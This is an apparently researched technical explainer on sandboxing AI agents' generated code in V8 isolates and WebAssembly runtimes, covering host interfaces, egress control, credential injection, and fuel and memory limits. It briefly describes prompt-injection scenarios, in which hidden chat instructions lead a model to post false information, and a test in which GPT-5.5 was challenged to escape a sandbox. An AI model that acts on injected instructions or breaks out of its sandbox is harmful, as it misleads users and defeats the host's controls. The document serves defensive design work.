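| 0.3 (June 2026) | Stable, current | Built-in asynchronous calls | Wasmtime 46 and later by default; jco experimentally |

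The tool jco runs components in JavaScript environments such as Node.js. Spin 4.0 also supports WASI 0.3, but it shipped with the March 2026 release candidate. Most compilers and language tools still produce components for 0.2. The Bytecode Alliance's *Migrating from WASI 0.2 to WASI 0.3* says that developers don't need to switch immediately, since hosts can still run 0.2 components.

WASI 0.3 mainly adds asynchronous calls, which let a program do other work while it waits for a reply. In 0.2, each component ran its own loop to check for replies, and Bytecode Alliance's *WASI 0.3* explains that these loops could not coordinate. This caused trouble when one component called a second, which then called the host. In 0.3, the host runs a single loop for all components. The new version also defines a world for middleware, a component that receives HTTP requests and forwards them. A developer could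 put middleware between agent code and the network to inspect each request.

WASI 0.2 represented network access with a `network` object. WASI.dev's *WASI 0.3* reports that 0.3 removes this object and grants network access at the level of the world. The world shows whether a component can use sockets at all, but the host still has to decide which addresses the component may contact.

The second change is that asynchronous calls let one instance of a component in Spin 4.0 handle several requests at once, whereas earlier versions created an instance for each request. Requests to the same instance now share global variables, and The Spin Project tells developers to review any code that uses them. An application that puts two users' agent code in one instance could therefore leak data between them even if the sandbox has no flaw.

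### Running Python and JavaScript

Languages such as Rust compile directly to WebAssembly. Python and JavaScript programs can create and run new code from text, so they need an interpreter at run time. Developers usually compile the interpreter to WebAssembly once and reuse it for every script. Wasmer, a company that makes another runtime, distributes packages containing such interpreters for Python, JavaScript and PHP.

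When a Python script tries to open a file, the interpreter calls a WASI function, which the host implements. If the host has not opened any directories for the guest, the call fails and the script receives an error. The script can do only what the interpreter's imports allow.

The engine validates the interpreter but not the script, which it treats as data. This makes bugs in the runtime's compiler harder to exploit. A hostile tenant who uploads a WebAssembly module can design it to trigger such a bug. Someone who controls only a Python script cannot choose the WebAssembly code that the compiler translates, because the developer chose the interpreter. That attacker would need to find a compiler bug that the interpreter's existing code already triggers.

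Interpretation also makes scripts slower. Unlike V8, an interpreter inside WebAssembly cannot add to its own compiled code, so it normally has to process the script step by step.

### A small case: MicroPython

In *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM*, Willison (2026) describes a sandbox he made for Datasette, his open-source tool for exploring data. Datasette's plugins run with all the application's permissions, so a faulty one can leak private data. He wanted to run code with limited memory and processor time, and with no access to files or networks except through functions he controls.

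He rejected JavaScript engines because they are complicated and because most Python packages that embed V8 are poorly maintained. Pyodide, the WebAssembly version of standard Python, did not support running inside a Python application on a server. He chose MicroPython, a small version of Python for microcontrollers, and ran it in Wasmtime. The whole WebAssembly file is 362 KB and includes 78 lines of C that connect Python code to host functions. The trade-off for the small size is that MicroPython has only part of Python's standard library.

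An agent often needs a variable from one snippet in the next, but the interpreter normally exits when a script ends. Willison solved this with a host function that returns the agent's next snippet. The interpreter calls this function, waits for a snippet, runs it, delivers the result through a second host function, and then calls the first again. All the variables stay in linear memory between snippets, so snippets in the same session can also interfere with each other. An application with several users should therefore give each of them a separate session.

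Wasmtime enforces the memory limit directly. To limit processor time, Willison uses Wasmtime's fuel, an allowance of operations. The default is 20 million units, but he isn't sure that's the right amount.

AI models wrote much of the package, including the C code. Willison says he is no C programmer, though he read the code, had two models explain it, and tested it heavily. A memory error in the C code can silently corrupt results or lead to calls to any host function the module imports, so Willison is too optimistic when he argues that a fatal flaw could at worst make the WebAssembly program fail with an exception. WebAssembly does keep such an error from reaching the Datasette process's memory, which is the more important protection.

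Willison also challenged GPT-5.5 to break out of the sandbox, and it had not succeeded when he wrote. One model's failure is weak evidence of security. He doesn't recommend the package to anyone unwilling to take a significant risk, and he hopes that companies with professional security teams will develop the approach further.

### A platform case: Akamai Agent Sandbox

Akamai, a large content-delivery and cloud company, offers a similar arrangement as a service, described in *An AI agent sandbox for agents that write and run code*. The agent is a Spin application in a WebAssembly sandbox on Akamai's servers. Any JavaScript or Python the agent writes runs in a restricted runtime nested inside that sandbox.

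Akamai says the service blocks outgoing connections by default, removes functions that could have unintended effects, and enforces resource limits that neither the agent nor its code can raise. It also claims that one customer's agent-generated code "can never touch another's". Akamai supports these claims with a description of the design, not with test results or an outside audit. No runtime can guarantee that customers' code will never interact, because that would require the runtime never to have a serious bug.

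The value of the inner layer depends on whether the nested runtime has its own linear memory, which Akamai doesn't specify. If it shares the agent's memory, a memory error in the interpreter could expose the agent's data, including any keys it holds. With a separate memory, the outer runtime would protect the agent as well. Developers can check this because the sandbox is part of Spin's open-source development kit.

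Akamai says that generated code has no outgoing network access by default, but also that it runs under the permissions the customer sets for the agent. A customer who allows the agent to contact a payment service should therefore check whether the agent's generated code can contact it too.

The service is a technical preview, and customers have to request access. Each step of an agent's work must finish in about a minute, and the agent then stops until its next instruction. The agent can save information between steps in a key-value store, and Akamai plans to add agents that keep running for days or weeks.

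## What decides what the code may do when there are no system calls to filter?

The host's developer decides by choosing which functions to give the guest. A system-call filter removes some operations from a fixed, general set, which includes opening a file and sending bytes. An isolate or a WebAssembly instance starts with almost none of these operations, and the developer adds functions written for the task.

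### What a system-call filter can examine

Suppose agent code in a container posts "Hello!" to a chat service. It makes one system call to connect to the service and another to send the message. A seccomp filter receives each call's number and arguments, which are all integers. In the first call, one argument is the memory address where the program stored the destination, and in the second, one is the memory address of the message.

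The filter cannot follow these addresses. According to the Linux kernel documentation, this rules out attacks in which a program changes a value after the filter has checked it but before the kernel uses it. It also prevents the filter from distinguishing the chat service from an attacker's server, or "Hello!" from a customer's medical records. A firewall can block particular destinations, but it usually can't inspect the content because programs encrypt what they send. The kernel documentation states that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox". It describes filtering as a way to expose less of the kernel, and leaves rules about a program's logic and the flow of information to other tools.

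A host function such as `post(text)` describes the same action in the application's terms. The host receives the operation's name and the unencrypted text, so it can refuse a message that is too long or contains a link. It also works on its own copy of the text, which the guest cannot change after the check.

### How a host loads agent code

On Cloudflare's platform, the host is an ordinary Worker with a binding called the Worker Loader. The binding's `load()` function takes a description of the sandbox and creates a Dynamic Worker from it. Three parts of the description matter most for security:

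- `modules` contains the program's source code.
- `env` contains the data and bindings that the program receives.
- `globalOutbound` controls the program's network access.

A second function, `get()`, also takes an ID and may reuse an isolate created earlier under the same ID. Cloudflare tells developers to use a new ID whenever anything in the description changes. An application that ignored this and used one ID for two users could run the second user's request with the first user's bindings. `load()` avoids the problem by creating a new Worker every time, so it is the better choice for one-off agent code.

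Fresh sandboxes cost a little more. Cloudflare includes 1,000 Dynamic Workers a month, then charges $0.002 per Worker per day, and every `load()` call counts as a new Worker. A million one-off snippets in a month would cost about $2,000, plus charges for requests and processor time.

### The chat room from start to finish

Varda and colleagues illustrate the loader with an agent that can use a chat room. The developer first writes a TypeScript interface:

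```ts
interface ChatRoom {
  getHistory(limit: number): Promise<Message[]>;
  subscribe(callback: (msg: Message) => void): Promise<Disposable>;
  post(text: string): Promise<void>;
}
```

`getHistory` returns the most recent messages, up to a limit the caller chooses. `subscribe` takes a function from the caller and runs it for each new message. `post` sends a message to the room. The model receives the interface as text, along with a definition of a message as an author, a time and a text.

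The host then connects the interface to the real chat service. It creates an object that implements the interface and puts a stub for that object in the guest's `env` under the name `CHAT_ROOM`. The stub stands in for the object inside the sandbox, and when the guest calls a function on it, the runtime carries the call to the original object in the host. The host then sets `globalOutbound` to `null`, which cuts the guest off from the network, and loads the program.

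Suppose a user asks what Alice has been saying. The model might write this:

```js
const recent = await env.CHAT_ROOM.getHistory(1000);
return recent.filter(m => m.author === "alice");
```

The first line sends the function's name and the number 1,000 to the host. The host's `getHistory` fetches the messages using the host's key and network access, and the runtime copies the list into the sandbox. The second line picks out Alice's messages and returns them to the host, which passes them to the model. If Alice wrote 30 of the 1,000 messages, the other 970 use no tokens, and any malicious instructions in them never reach the model.

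Because the two Workers usually share a thread, Cloudflare says, a call between them is almost as fast as an ordinary function call.

A stub is a capability in the strict sense, unlike an API key, which works for anyone who copies it. According to Cloudflare's *Bindings*, a stub has no global identifier, and a guest cannot forge one or obtain one except by being given it.

A program can also give the host a capability. When it calls `subscribe`, it passes the host a stub for one of its own functions, and the host calls that function whenever a message arrives. The host has to treat the function as untrusted code that may fail or never finish.

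### Narrowing the interface

An agent that only summarises conversations doesn't need all of this, and a faulty or hijacked program could misuse whatever it doesn't need.

Removing `post` prevents the agent from writing to the room. Otherwise, an instruction hidden in someone's message could lead the model to write a program that posts false information under the agent's name. With the network also blocked, the program can output only its return value and logs, both of which go to the host.

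`getHistory` has no parameter for the room, so the host chooses it, which keeps the program out of other conversations. If the function accepted a room name, a program could read every room that the host's API key opens. When the host creates a stub, it can attach settings called props, such as a room's name and API key. The host's functions can read the props, but the guest cannot. One class can therefore serve both Alice's agent and Bob's agent, each with its own room and key.

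Capping the history limits how much of the room the program can read. In the original interface, a program can request a million messages, which may be everything ever written in the room. If the host returns at most 50, the program can't reach older ones by calling the function again, because the interface has no way to request them. But `subscribe` weakens the cap, since a program that keeps running could collect every new message. A developer who caps the history should usually remove `subscribe` as well.

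That leaves a single function, which returns up to 50 recent messages from one room. The developer could restrict the code further by offering a function that returns only Alice's messages, so that other people's never enter the sandbox. But then every new kind of question would need a new host function, and the agent would lose much of the flexibility that makes writing code worthwhile.

Cloudflare also gives a version of the example for an agent that can only post. The class in this version has one function, `post`, and the host adds the bot's name to the front of each message. The guest cannot choose another room or remove the name. Unless the host removes line breaks, the guest may still be able to imitate someone else by putting a line break and another name in brackets in its message.

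The host can restrict storage similarly by wrapping a key-value store in a class with only `get` and `put`, and adding the customer's prefix to each key. When customer 42's program requests `settings`, the host looks up `customer-42:settings`. The program cannot list or delete keys because the class has no methods for either, but it can still destroy a value by overwriting it. WASI restricts file access in the same way, through directories that the host opens for the program.

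### Controlling outgoing traffic

If the host sets `globalOutbound` to `null`, the guest gets an exception whenever it calls `fetch()` to make an HTTP request or `connect()` to open a TCP connection. The host can instead supply one of its own classes as a gateway, which receives all of this traffic and can inspect, change or block it. If the host omits the setting, the guest inherits the host's network access, which Cloudflare says usually means the whole public internet.

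The guest therefore has network access by default, whereas it gets no bindings unless the host provides them. Carey's statement that outside requests fail unless the host enables them is true only when the host has set `globalOutbound` to `null`. A developer can easily miss that this setting is missing, because a program that doesn't need the network works just as well with access to it.

Cloudflare's *Egress control* describes blocking internet access and then providing specific bindings as the most secure design. It suggests a gateway for programs that depend on existing HTTP libraries, because those libraries would stop working without `fetch()`.

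### Adding the secret on the way out

A gateway can also add credentials to HTTP requests, which developers call credential injection. Code Mode's supervising program does this for MCP servers. In Cloudflare's example, the guest requests `https://api.example.com/data` without a key. The runtime passes the request to the gateway, which runs in the host and checks the domain. The gateway has a token for that domain, so it adds one header with the token and another that identifies the customer. It then forwards the request, and the guest receives only the response.

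Credential injection prevents the guest from stealing the token, but the guest can still misuse the service while running, because the gateway adds the token to every request for that domain.

A real gateway should do more than Cloudflare's example. The example forwards requests for all other domains unchanged, so a program could fetch private data from the API and send it to any server on the internet. It also checks only the domain, so it would add the token to an unencrypted request. If a service repeats request headers in its responses, as some debugging tools do, the gateway also has to remove the token before returning the response.

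Cloudflare brought the technique to its container sandboxes in April 2026. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) compares it with two common alternatives. The simpler one puts an API token in the sandbox, where a compromised program can steal it. The other gives the sandbox a token that proves its identity, which it exchanges for a short-lived access token. This method reduces the damage from a theft, but many services don't support it.

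Interception is harder with containers, because a program in a container encrypts its own web traffic and a proxy outside would normally receive data it can't read. Cloudflare therefore creates a separate certificate authority for each sandbox and makes the sandbox trust it, which lets the proxy decrypt requests. An isolate doesn't need this for HTTP, because `fetch()` is a host function, so the host receives the request before it is encrypted.

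The rules can also change while a container runs. For example, a host can allow requests to GitHub and the npm package registry while the agent installs libraries, then block all HTTP requests before the agent starts work.

### Typed interfaces or HTTP filtering?

Varda and colleagues argue that developers should prefer a TypeScript interface to a filtered HTTP connection unless they need compatibility with existing software. One reason they give is that a TypeScript interface takes fewer tokens to describe. Their description of the chat room takes 18 lines in TypeScript and more than 80 in OpenAPI, a standard format for describing HTTP services. They acknowledge that HTTP may suit a well-known service that the model learned to use in training.

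They argue that wrappers are more secure than filters because a filter has to interpret every request completely before deciding whether to allow it. HTTP requests have many headers and parameters, any of which could change the request's meaning. A developer who writes a wrapper only has to implement the functions the agent should have.

One of Cloudflare's examples for containers allows only GET requests, which by convention read data without changing it. This rule can still let harmful requests through, because some services don't follow the convention and a GET request can carry stolen data out in its address. It also blocks harmless requests, because many services accept searches only as POST requests.

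If a developer doesn't know about a feature of the service, a wrapper doesn't expose it, but a filter that blocks known dangers lets requests for it through. A filter that allows only listed requests is safer, but the developer must describe each permitted request exactly.

The argument depends on a narrow interface, but a typed interface can be very broad. A function `query(sql: string)` has a type, but the guest can put any database command in the string. Cloudflare's own library for large APIs takes a general `request` function from the host and builds the `search()` and `execute()` tools around it. Nobody is likely to write a careful wrapper for each of more than 2,500 operations, so the limits have to come from the `request` function or the permissions of the key it uses.

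The compiler removes TypeScript's types when it turns a program into JavaScript, and Cloudflare doesn't require a schema for calls between Workers. A guest can therefore pass text to a function that expects a number, so the host has to check what it receives. In the WebAssembly component model, the runtime enforces the declared types.

Varda and colleagues give no figures for how often wrappers and filters fail in practice. Their reasoning is convincing for small interfaces, but it assumes the wrapper is correct.

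### When the wrapper is wrong

The wrapper runs in the host with the host's keys, so a mistake in it can expose data even if the sandbox works perfectly. Here is a plausible attempt at the capped history:

```js
async getHistory(limit) {
  const messages = await this.loadRoom();
  return messages.slice(-Math.min(limit, 50));
}
```

In JavaScript, `slice(-50)` returns the last 50 items of a list. `Math.min` picks the smaller of two numbers, so a request for 1,000 messages returns 50, as the developer intended. But a request for 0 messages leads to `slice(-0)`, which returns the entire list, and a request for −5 returns everything except the five oldest messages. The function should accept only whole numbers from 1 to 50, because checking only that the limit is a number would still allow 0 and −5.

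The code also mistakenly lets the guest bypass the cap. `loadRoom` is an ordinary method of the same class, so the guest can call it directly through the stub and get the whole history. Renaming the method `#loadRoom` fixes this, because the `#` makes it private in JavaScript and Cloudflare hides a class's private members from callers. TypeScript's `private` keyword would not work, because it is removed along with the types when the code is compiled to JavaScript.

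The storage wrapper needs the colon between the customer prefix and the key to keep customers' data separate. Without it, the prefix `customer-4` and the key `2settings` would combine into `customer-42settings`, which is also where customer 42's `settings` would be stored. Customer 4's program could then read and overwrite that data.

These mistakes are small and easy to fix, and a developer can test a function with one parameter quite thoroughly. Testing a filter for a whole HTTP service is much more work. The wrapper still deserves the same kind of review as login code, because it also controls who can access what.

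### One function for every call

Host functions can also control what happens when a program fails halfway. *Beyond Static Endpoints* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents ToolPro, a system that lets agents send short programs to a web service. The service runs them in Wasmtime on its own side of the network, so a program can make many calls without a round trip to the agent for each.

The model writes the program in Rust. ToolPro rewrites it so that every outside action goes through one host function, then compiles it to WebAssembly. The host function takes the name of an operation, its arguments, and a READ or WRITE label. ToolPro checks the label against the service's declaration for that operation. The program has no other network access and no file access.

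The labels are meant to make retries safe. When a program fails, ToolPro uses the error messages to repair it, then runs it again from the beginning. An ordinary rerun would repeat everything the program had already done, such as placing an order.

Suppose a program uploads ten files and crashes after the sixth. ToolPro has recorded each completed write with its arguments and result. When the repaired program repeats the first six uploads, ToolPro returns the recorded results without contacting the service, so the seventh upload is the first one sent. Each record can replace only one write per run, so a program that deliberately makes the same write twice still gets two writes. If the repaired program changes the arguments or order of the recorded writes, ToolPro abandons the program and the agent makes its calls one at a time.

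Liu and colleagues describe this as running each write exactly once, but the guarantee covers only writes that ToolPro has recorded as finished. If the service completes a write but its reply is lost, ToolPro has no record of the write and may repeat it in a rerun. Some services accept an idempotency key, a unique label that lets them recognise a repeated request, and ToolPro uses these keys where it can. ToolPro also repeats all reads, which may return different results because of the program's own earlier writes. For example, a program that changes an order only if its status is "delivered" might take a different path in the rerun if the first run already changed that status.

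In the main experiment, Liu and colleagues tested ToolPro on three open-source applications: Memos for notes, Directus for databases and MinIO for file storage. Each application had two ten-call workflows, one that only read data and one that also wrote it. The model was Qwen3-Max-Instruct, the client was in Beijing and the server was in Sydney. On all six workflows, ToolPro was faster than a baseline agent that chose each call separately, and it reduced the data sent by the client by up to 85.3%.

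They then tried four harder workflows, with branches, related changes to several records, and in one case two services:

| Workflows | Time, separate calls | Time, ToolPro | Accuracy, separate calls | Accuracy, ToolPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three on a single service | 30.16 s | 17.91 s | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| One across two services | 52.68 s | 24.54 s | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The paper's headline figures, a 53.4% reduction in time and a 96.1% reduction in client traffic, come from the workflow across two services. Most of the paper's results are averages of five runs, so the accuracy figures for that workflow probably represent one success out of five and four out of five. The improvement is large, but so few runs are weak evidence for its exact size.

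On the three single-service workflows, turning off the replay of writes raised the average time from 17.92 to 21.45 seconds. ToolPro also had to abandon the program in 3 of 15 runs, compared with none when replay was on.

A program takes time to write and compile, so it doesn't always pay off. ToolPro estimates the benefit for a task with N calls as

time saved = (N − 1) × (network delay + model's time per decision) − build time

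For the Memos workflow with ten writes, the model took about 7.5 seconds to write the program and the compiler took another 5.2. To make up for these 12.7 seconds, the program has to save more than 1.4 seconds on each of the nine round trips it avoids. In a test with eight calls and a network delay of 1 millisecond, ToolPro's step-by-step mode took 14.5 seconds and the program took 15.5. When the delay was 2 seconds, the step-by-step mode took 30.5 seconds and the program took 17.5. ToolPro uses an estimate of this break-even point to choose between the two. An agent that wrote JavaScript for an isolate would avoid the compilation to WebAssembly, which took more than a quarter of the total time in the Memos workflows.

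Liu and colleagues measured ToolPro's speed, traffic and accuracy but did not test it against hostile programs. The labels stop a program from accidentally repeating a write, but a program shaped by a prompt injection can still make any write the service allows. A host could use the same labels to refuse all writes during a read-only task, or to ask a person before each write.

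## How are runaway loops and memory use stopped?

A program that calls only permitted functions can still loop forever or fill the machine's memory. On an ordinary server, Linux limits such programs with control groups, which cap the memory and processor time of a group of processes.

These caps don't help much when many guests share a process. If one guest keeps allocating memory, the process reaches its cap, and the kernel may kill it along with every other guest in it. If a guest loops forever, the kernel can pause its thread to let other threads run, but the thread later resumes the same loop, and the other guests on that thread never run. The runtime therefore has to limit each guest itself, and the kernel's caps protect the rest of the machine if the runtime's limits fail.

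### Counting instructions with fuel

Fuel is an allowance of WebAssembly instructions. When Wasmtime compiles a guest, it adds code that counts the instructions as they run and regularly compares the count with the allowance. According to Wasmtime's documentation, most instructions use one unit of fuel, and a few, such as the one that marks the start of a loop, use none. A guest traps when it runs out of fuel. It cannot skip the checks, because they are part of its compiled code.

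Suppose an agent writes a loop that adds 1 to a counter and never exits, and the host gives it 1,000,000,000 units. Each round takes five instructions, which read the counter, load the number 1, add the two, store the result and jump back. The fuel therefore lasts for about

1,000,000,000 ÷ 5 = 200,000,000 rounds

The loop traps at the same point on an idle laptop and on an overloaded server, even if the server takes ten times as long to get there. With a one-second timeout, the loop might instead complete 500 million rounds on the laptop and 50 million on the server. A timeout can also stop a harmless program just because the machine is busy.

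A real program stops at the same point every time only if everything else about the run is also the same. Wasmtime's *Deterministic Wasm Execution* lists things that can differ, including clocks, files, the exact bits of an invalid floating-point result, and whether the machine has enough free memory when the program requests more. An agent's program that fetches live data will rarely meet these conditions.

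Running out of fuel stops a program at a repeatable point, but it can still leave work half finished. If a program runs out between updating two records, only the first update takes effect. Fuel makes this failure easier to reproduce, but the host has to repair the records.

Choosing a fuel limit is difficult. A Wasmtime developer writes in Bytecode Alliance's *git-wasmtime* (2026) that "we've never made any guarantees about what one unit of fuel means", so a limit that works now may be too small after an upgrade. With Python, fuel counts the interpreter's instructions, and one line of a script can take hundreds or thousands of them. This helps explain why Willison was unsure how much fuel to allow.

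### Checking a clock with epochs

Epoch interruption adds less overhead because the guest doesn't count anything. The engine has a shared counter, called the epoch, which the host increases at regular intervals. Each guest has a deadline, and its compiled code compares the epoch with that deadline at the start of every function and every time a loop repeats.

For example, a host might increase the epoch every 10 milliseconds and set a guest's deadline 100 ticks ahead. The guest may start just before a tick or just after one, so it gets between 990 and 1,000 milliseconds, plus the short time until its next check. Time spent waiting for a host function also counts toward the deadline.

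| | Fuel | Epochs |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Instructions | Elapsed time |
| Cost | Higher: the same code ran up to 2–3 times faster with epochs in some measurements | A slowdown of about 10%, or 14.4% on one benchmark |
| Precision | Close to a single instruction | About one tick |
| Stops at the same point each time | Yes, if everything else is the same | No |

The 10% figure comes from Wasmtime's *Interrupting Wasm Execution*. The 14.4% figure comes from the documentation of Wasmtime's settings and was measured on a benchmark that uses the SpiderMonkey JavaScript engine, so it is probably the better estimate for agent code that runs in an interpreter. Wasmtime's developers are also working on a method that added 2.8% overhead on the same benchmark. In this method, the guest reads from a designated page of memory at each check, and the host interrupts the guest by making that page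 inaccessible.

Epochs are usually better for a server that only needs to protect itself. Fuel suits a service whose results must not depend on how busy the machine is, such as one that compares two agents' programs under the same budget. Both methods can also pause a guest instead of ending it, so the host can give many guests short turns on one thread.

A single instruction can still take a long time. The `memory.copy` instruction checks the epoch once, then copies as many bytes as the guest requested. Wasmtime's extreme example is a guest that copies all 128 GiB of its memory without interruption. A memory cap shortens the longest possible copy, and a host that uses fuel can deduct it for each byte copied.

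### Caps on memory and tables

A WebAssembly guest must request more linear memory from the runtime, and Wasmtime's *limits.rs* shows how a host can approve or refuse each request. A refused request returns −1, and the guest can keep running with the memory it has. The host can instead trap the guest, which makes the cause of the failure easier to find.

By default, Wasmtime enforces only the maximum memory size that the module declares. A module that declares none can grow a 32-bit memory to 4 GiB. Tables also need a cap, because each entry takes 8 bytes on a 64-bit machine. A table with 100 million entries uses 800 MB, however small the linear memory is.

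The standard cap applies to each memory separately, and a guest can have up to 10,000 memories by default. If the host allows 64 MiB per memory, the total can still reach

10,000 × 64 MiB = 625 GiB

A host that accepts modules from strangers should limit the number of memories and tables as well as their size. This matters less when the module is an interpreter the developer chose, because a Python script running in it can't add memories to the module.

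The runtime sets a separate limit on the stack for nested function calls, and a guest that exceeds it normally traps. But if the host allows 2 MiB of stack on a thread that has only 512 KiB left, the guest exhausts the thread's stack before reaching the limit. According to Wasmtime's documentation, this typically aborts the whole process, including all the other guests.

### Limits on Cloudflare's isolates

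V8 lets the host stop a running script from another thread, so a platform can end a loop without ending the process. Cloudflare sets these limits for Workers that handle HTTP requests:

| | Free plan | Paid plan |
|---|---|---|
| CPU time per request | 10 ms | 30 s by default, up to 5 min |
| Memory per isolate | 128 MB | 128 MB |
| Outgoing requests per invocation | 50 external, 1,000 to Cloudflare's services | 10,000 by default, up to 10 million |
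| Connections waiting for a reply to start | 6 | 6 |

An invocation is one run of a Worker, for example to answer one request. CPU time excludes time spent waiting for the network. The average Worker uses about 2.2 ms of it per request. Elapsed time has no limit while the client stays connected, so a long-lived connection can keep one invocation running for hours.

Cloudflare does not always stop a Worker that reaches a limit. A Worker can occasionally exceed its CPU limit, and Cloudflare terminates it only if it does so consistently. All the requests in an isolate share its 128 MB of memory. If the isolate exceeds this, Cloudflare usually lets those requests finish and sends new ones to a fresh isolate. A Worker that tries to open a seventh connection has to wait until one of the other six gets a reply.

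Other isolate platforms have similar limits. Bunny.net's *Limits*, for example, allows 30 seconds of CPU time, 128 MB of memory and 50 outgoing requests.

A Dynamic Worker has the limits of the customer's plan unless the host sets lower ones. On a paid plan, a faulty snippet can use 30 seconds of CPU time and send 10,000 outgoing requests. If each request goes to a service that charges one cent per call, the total is $100. The limit on outgoing requests was 1,000 until February 2026, when Cloudflare's *Workers are no longer limited to 1000 subrequests* (2026) announced the increase and suggested setting lower limits to protect against runaway code.

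Cloudflare's *Custom resource limits* shows how to set them when loading the program:

```js
limits: { cpuMs: 10, subRequests: 5 }
```

A Dynamic Worker throws an exception as soon as it reaches either limit. Ten milliseconds is plenty for filtering a list of messages but may be too little for parsing a large file. The host can set another limit each time it calls the program, and the lower of the two applies. These settings don't limit memory use.

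Cloudflare also limits how many generated programs can run at once. According to Cloudflare's *Limits*, a single Worker request can have requests in progress to at most four different Dynamic Workers. The limit is ten for a Durable Object, a kind of Worker with its own storage that many requests can share. Several requests to the same Dynamic Worker count as one.

None of these limits stops an agent from writing a new program each time the last one fails, so the supervising program has to limit the number of attempts or the total cost of a task. Cloudflare offers an account-wide spending limit, but once the account reaches it, Cloudflare can reject requests from all of the customer's users.

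### When the host does the work

A guest's CPU and memory limits don't cover everything it can make the host do. In the original chat-room interface, calling `getHistory(1000000)` uses little of the guest's CPU or memory, but the host has to fetch a million messages and hold them in its own memory. The host is an ordinary Worker with 128 MB, and it may be serving other users at the same time. Capping the history at 50 messages therefore protects the host as well as the messages.

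Host functions can also take a long time. Fuel and epochs affect only WebAssembly code, so neither can interrupt a guest that is waiting for a slow database query. Wasmtime recommends asynchronous host functions, so that the host can cancel a slow call with an ordinary timeout. A host function can also reduce the guest's remaining fuel in proportion to the work it does, so that this work counts against the same limit as the guest's own code.

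### The February 2026 advisory

Wasmtime's own host functions had this weakness. On 24 February 2026 its developers published a security advisory, numbered GHSA-852m-cvvp-9p4w, about guests that could exhaust the host's resources through WASI. As GCVE's *GHSA-852M-CVVP-9P4W* (2026) records, there were several ways to do it:

- A guest could create any number of handles, and the host had to store a record of each.
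- Some functions created a buffer in the host's memory whose size the guest chose.
- Others made the host hold an unlimited amount of data for the guest.
- A guest could pass a very large string or list, which the host then copied. In some cases the memory needed grew with the square of the input's size.

A cap on a guest's linear memory doesn't cover memory the host allocates elsewhere on the guest's behalf. Wasmtime is written in Rust, where a program aborts by default if it fails to get memory. One guest could therefore crash the process and stop every other guest running in it.

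The flaw didn't let guests read or change data, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-27204* (2026) rates its severity at 6.5 out of 10. But the flaw affected WASI 0.1 and 0.2 and any host function in the component model that accepts strings or lists, including functions developers had written themselves.

The developers added four limits:

| What the host can limit | Default in version 42 |
|---|---|
| Resources, such as open files, that a guest can hold | 1 million |
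| Data a guest can pass to the host in one call ("hostcall fuel") | 128 MiB |
| Random bytes a guest can request at once | 64 MiB |
| Size of the headers in an HTTP request or response | 32 KiB |

The Wasmtime developers also released fixes for four older version lines, but upgrading to one of them doesn't provide protection by itself. Strict limits could have broken existing programs, so the developers set the defaults in these versions very high. Crichton, the developer who prepared the fix for version 24, mentions 2 GiB as an example. Anyone who stays on an older version line has to lower the limits by hand, and a scanner that checks only version numbers will report the system as fixed even if they haven't.

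The advisory's claim that users of version 42 shouldn't need to adjust the limits seems too optimistic for a server with many guests. Hostcall fuel applies to each call separately, so if 100 guests each pass 128 MiB at the same moment, the host needs 12.5 GiB. One guest can cause the same problem with 100 calls in a row if the host function keeps the data, for example in a list of log messages. A host that runs short snippets could reasonably allow 1 MiB per call and limit how much data it keeps for each guest.

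The developers have kept finding places that need limits. In March 2026, Crichton proposed in the Bytecode Alliance's development log to apply hostcall fuel to data passed between two guests, because the host temporarily holds a copy of it. By default, Wasmtime now stops a guest from creating more than 100,000 component handles, since a guest can create some kinds of handle without calling a host function.

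## What can agent code not do there, and when does it need a container instead?

Code in an isolate or a WebAssembly instance can compute and call host functions, but it cannot start another program. This is a serious limit for agents that work on software, because they spend much of their time running existing tools such as compilers and test runners.

### One task that fits and one that doesn't

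Suppose a sales manager asks an agent which customers have both an overdue invoice and an open complaint. The customer list, the invoices and the complaints are in three services, and the host supplies a binding for each. The agent might write:

```js
const [customers, invoices, complaints] = await Promise.all([
  env.CRM.listCustomers(),
  env.BILLING.listOverdue(),
  env.SUPPORT.listOpen(),
]);
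const owing = new Set(invoices.map(i => i.customerId));
const unhappy = new Set(complaints.map(c => c.customerId));
return customers.filter(c => owing.has(c.id) && unhappy.has(c.id));
```

The first statement sends all three requests at once and waits for the replies. The next two lines collect the customer IDs from the invoices and the complaints, and the last line returns the customers whose IDs appear in both. The program needs no files, packages or processes, so it can run in an isolate. The most likely problem is memory. If each service returns 10,000 records of 1 KB, the raw data is about 30 MB, which should fit within Cloudflare's limit of 128 MB. With 100,000 records from each service, it would be 300 MB, and the host functions would have to do some of the filtering.

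Suppose a user asks the agent to fix a bug in a software project. On a laptop, the agent would run `git clone` to copy the project, `npm install` to fetch the packages it depends on, and `npm test` to run its tests. Each command starts at least one new program, which an isolate cannot do.

The host could replace the first two commands, since copying a repository and downloading packages are well-defined operations. Running the tests is harder because `npm test` runs whatever command the project's developers chose, which may compile a C module, start a database or open a browser. Nobody can write host functions for all of these in advance. *Project Think* (2026), sysdesign-wiki's notes on a Cloudflare post of the same name, lists `git clone`, `npm test` and `cargo build` (which compiles Rust programs) as work for a full Linux sandbox.

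### What is missing

| Missing | What the agent can't do | Partial substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Shell and child processes | Run `git`, a compiler or a project's own test command | Host functions for particular operations |
| Native binaries | Convert a video with an existing tool, or start a database server | A WebAssembly version, or a remote service |
| Most compiled Python packages | Use scientific libraries as published | Versions that someone has compiled for WebAssembly |
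| Lasting files | Carry on with the same project in the next snippet | A virtual filesystem in the host |
| UDP and ordinary listening sockets | Start a local web server and test it | Outgoing HTTP and TCP |
| Threads | Spread a long calculation over several processor cores | Several isolates, at most four at a time per request on Cloudflare |
| GPU | Run or train a model locally | A hosted model behind a binding |

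Cloudflare doesn't allow threads because a program could use one as a precise clock to time the processor and work out other tenants' secrets. The isolate can still wait for several services at once, as the program above does, because waiting takes no processor time.

Some of the gaps are easy to miss until a program runs. Many npm packages check for Node.js modules such as `child_process` when they load, so Cloudflare provides stubs for `child_process`, `worker_threads`, `dgram` (the UDP module) and others. A program can import these stubs, but they don't do the modules' work. A package can therefore load normally and fail only when the program reaches the function it needs, perhaps after the program has already changed something in an outside service. The model can at least learn what went wrong from an error at that point, and Cloudflare says its own Node.js functions throw a clear error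 where they can't match the original behaviour.

Requests to the same Durable Object can share temporary in-memory files, even if they come from different users. An application that handles several users in one Durable Object must therefore keep each user's files separate.

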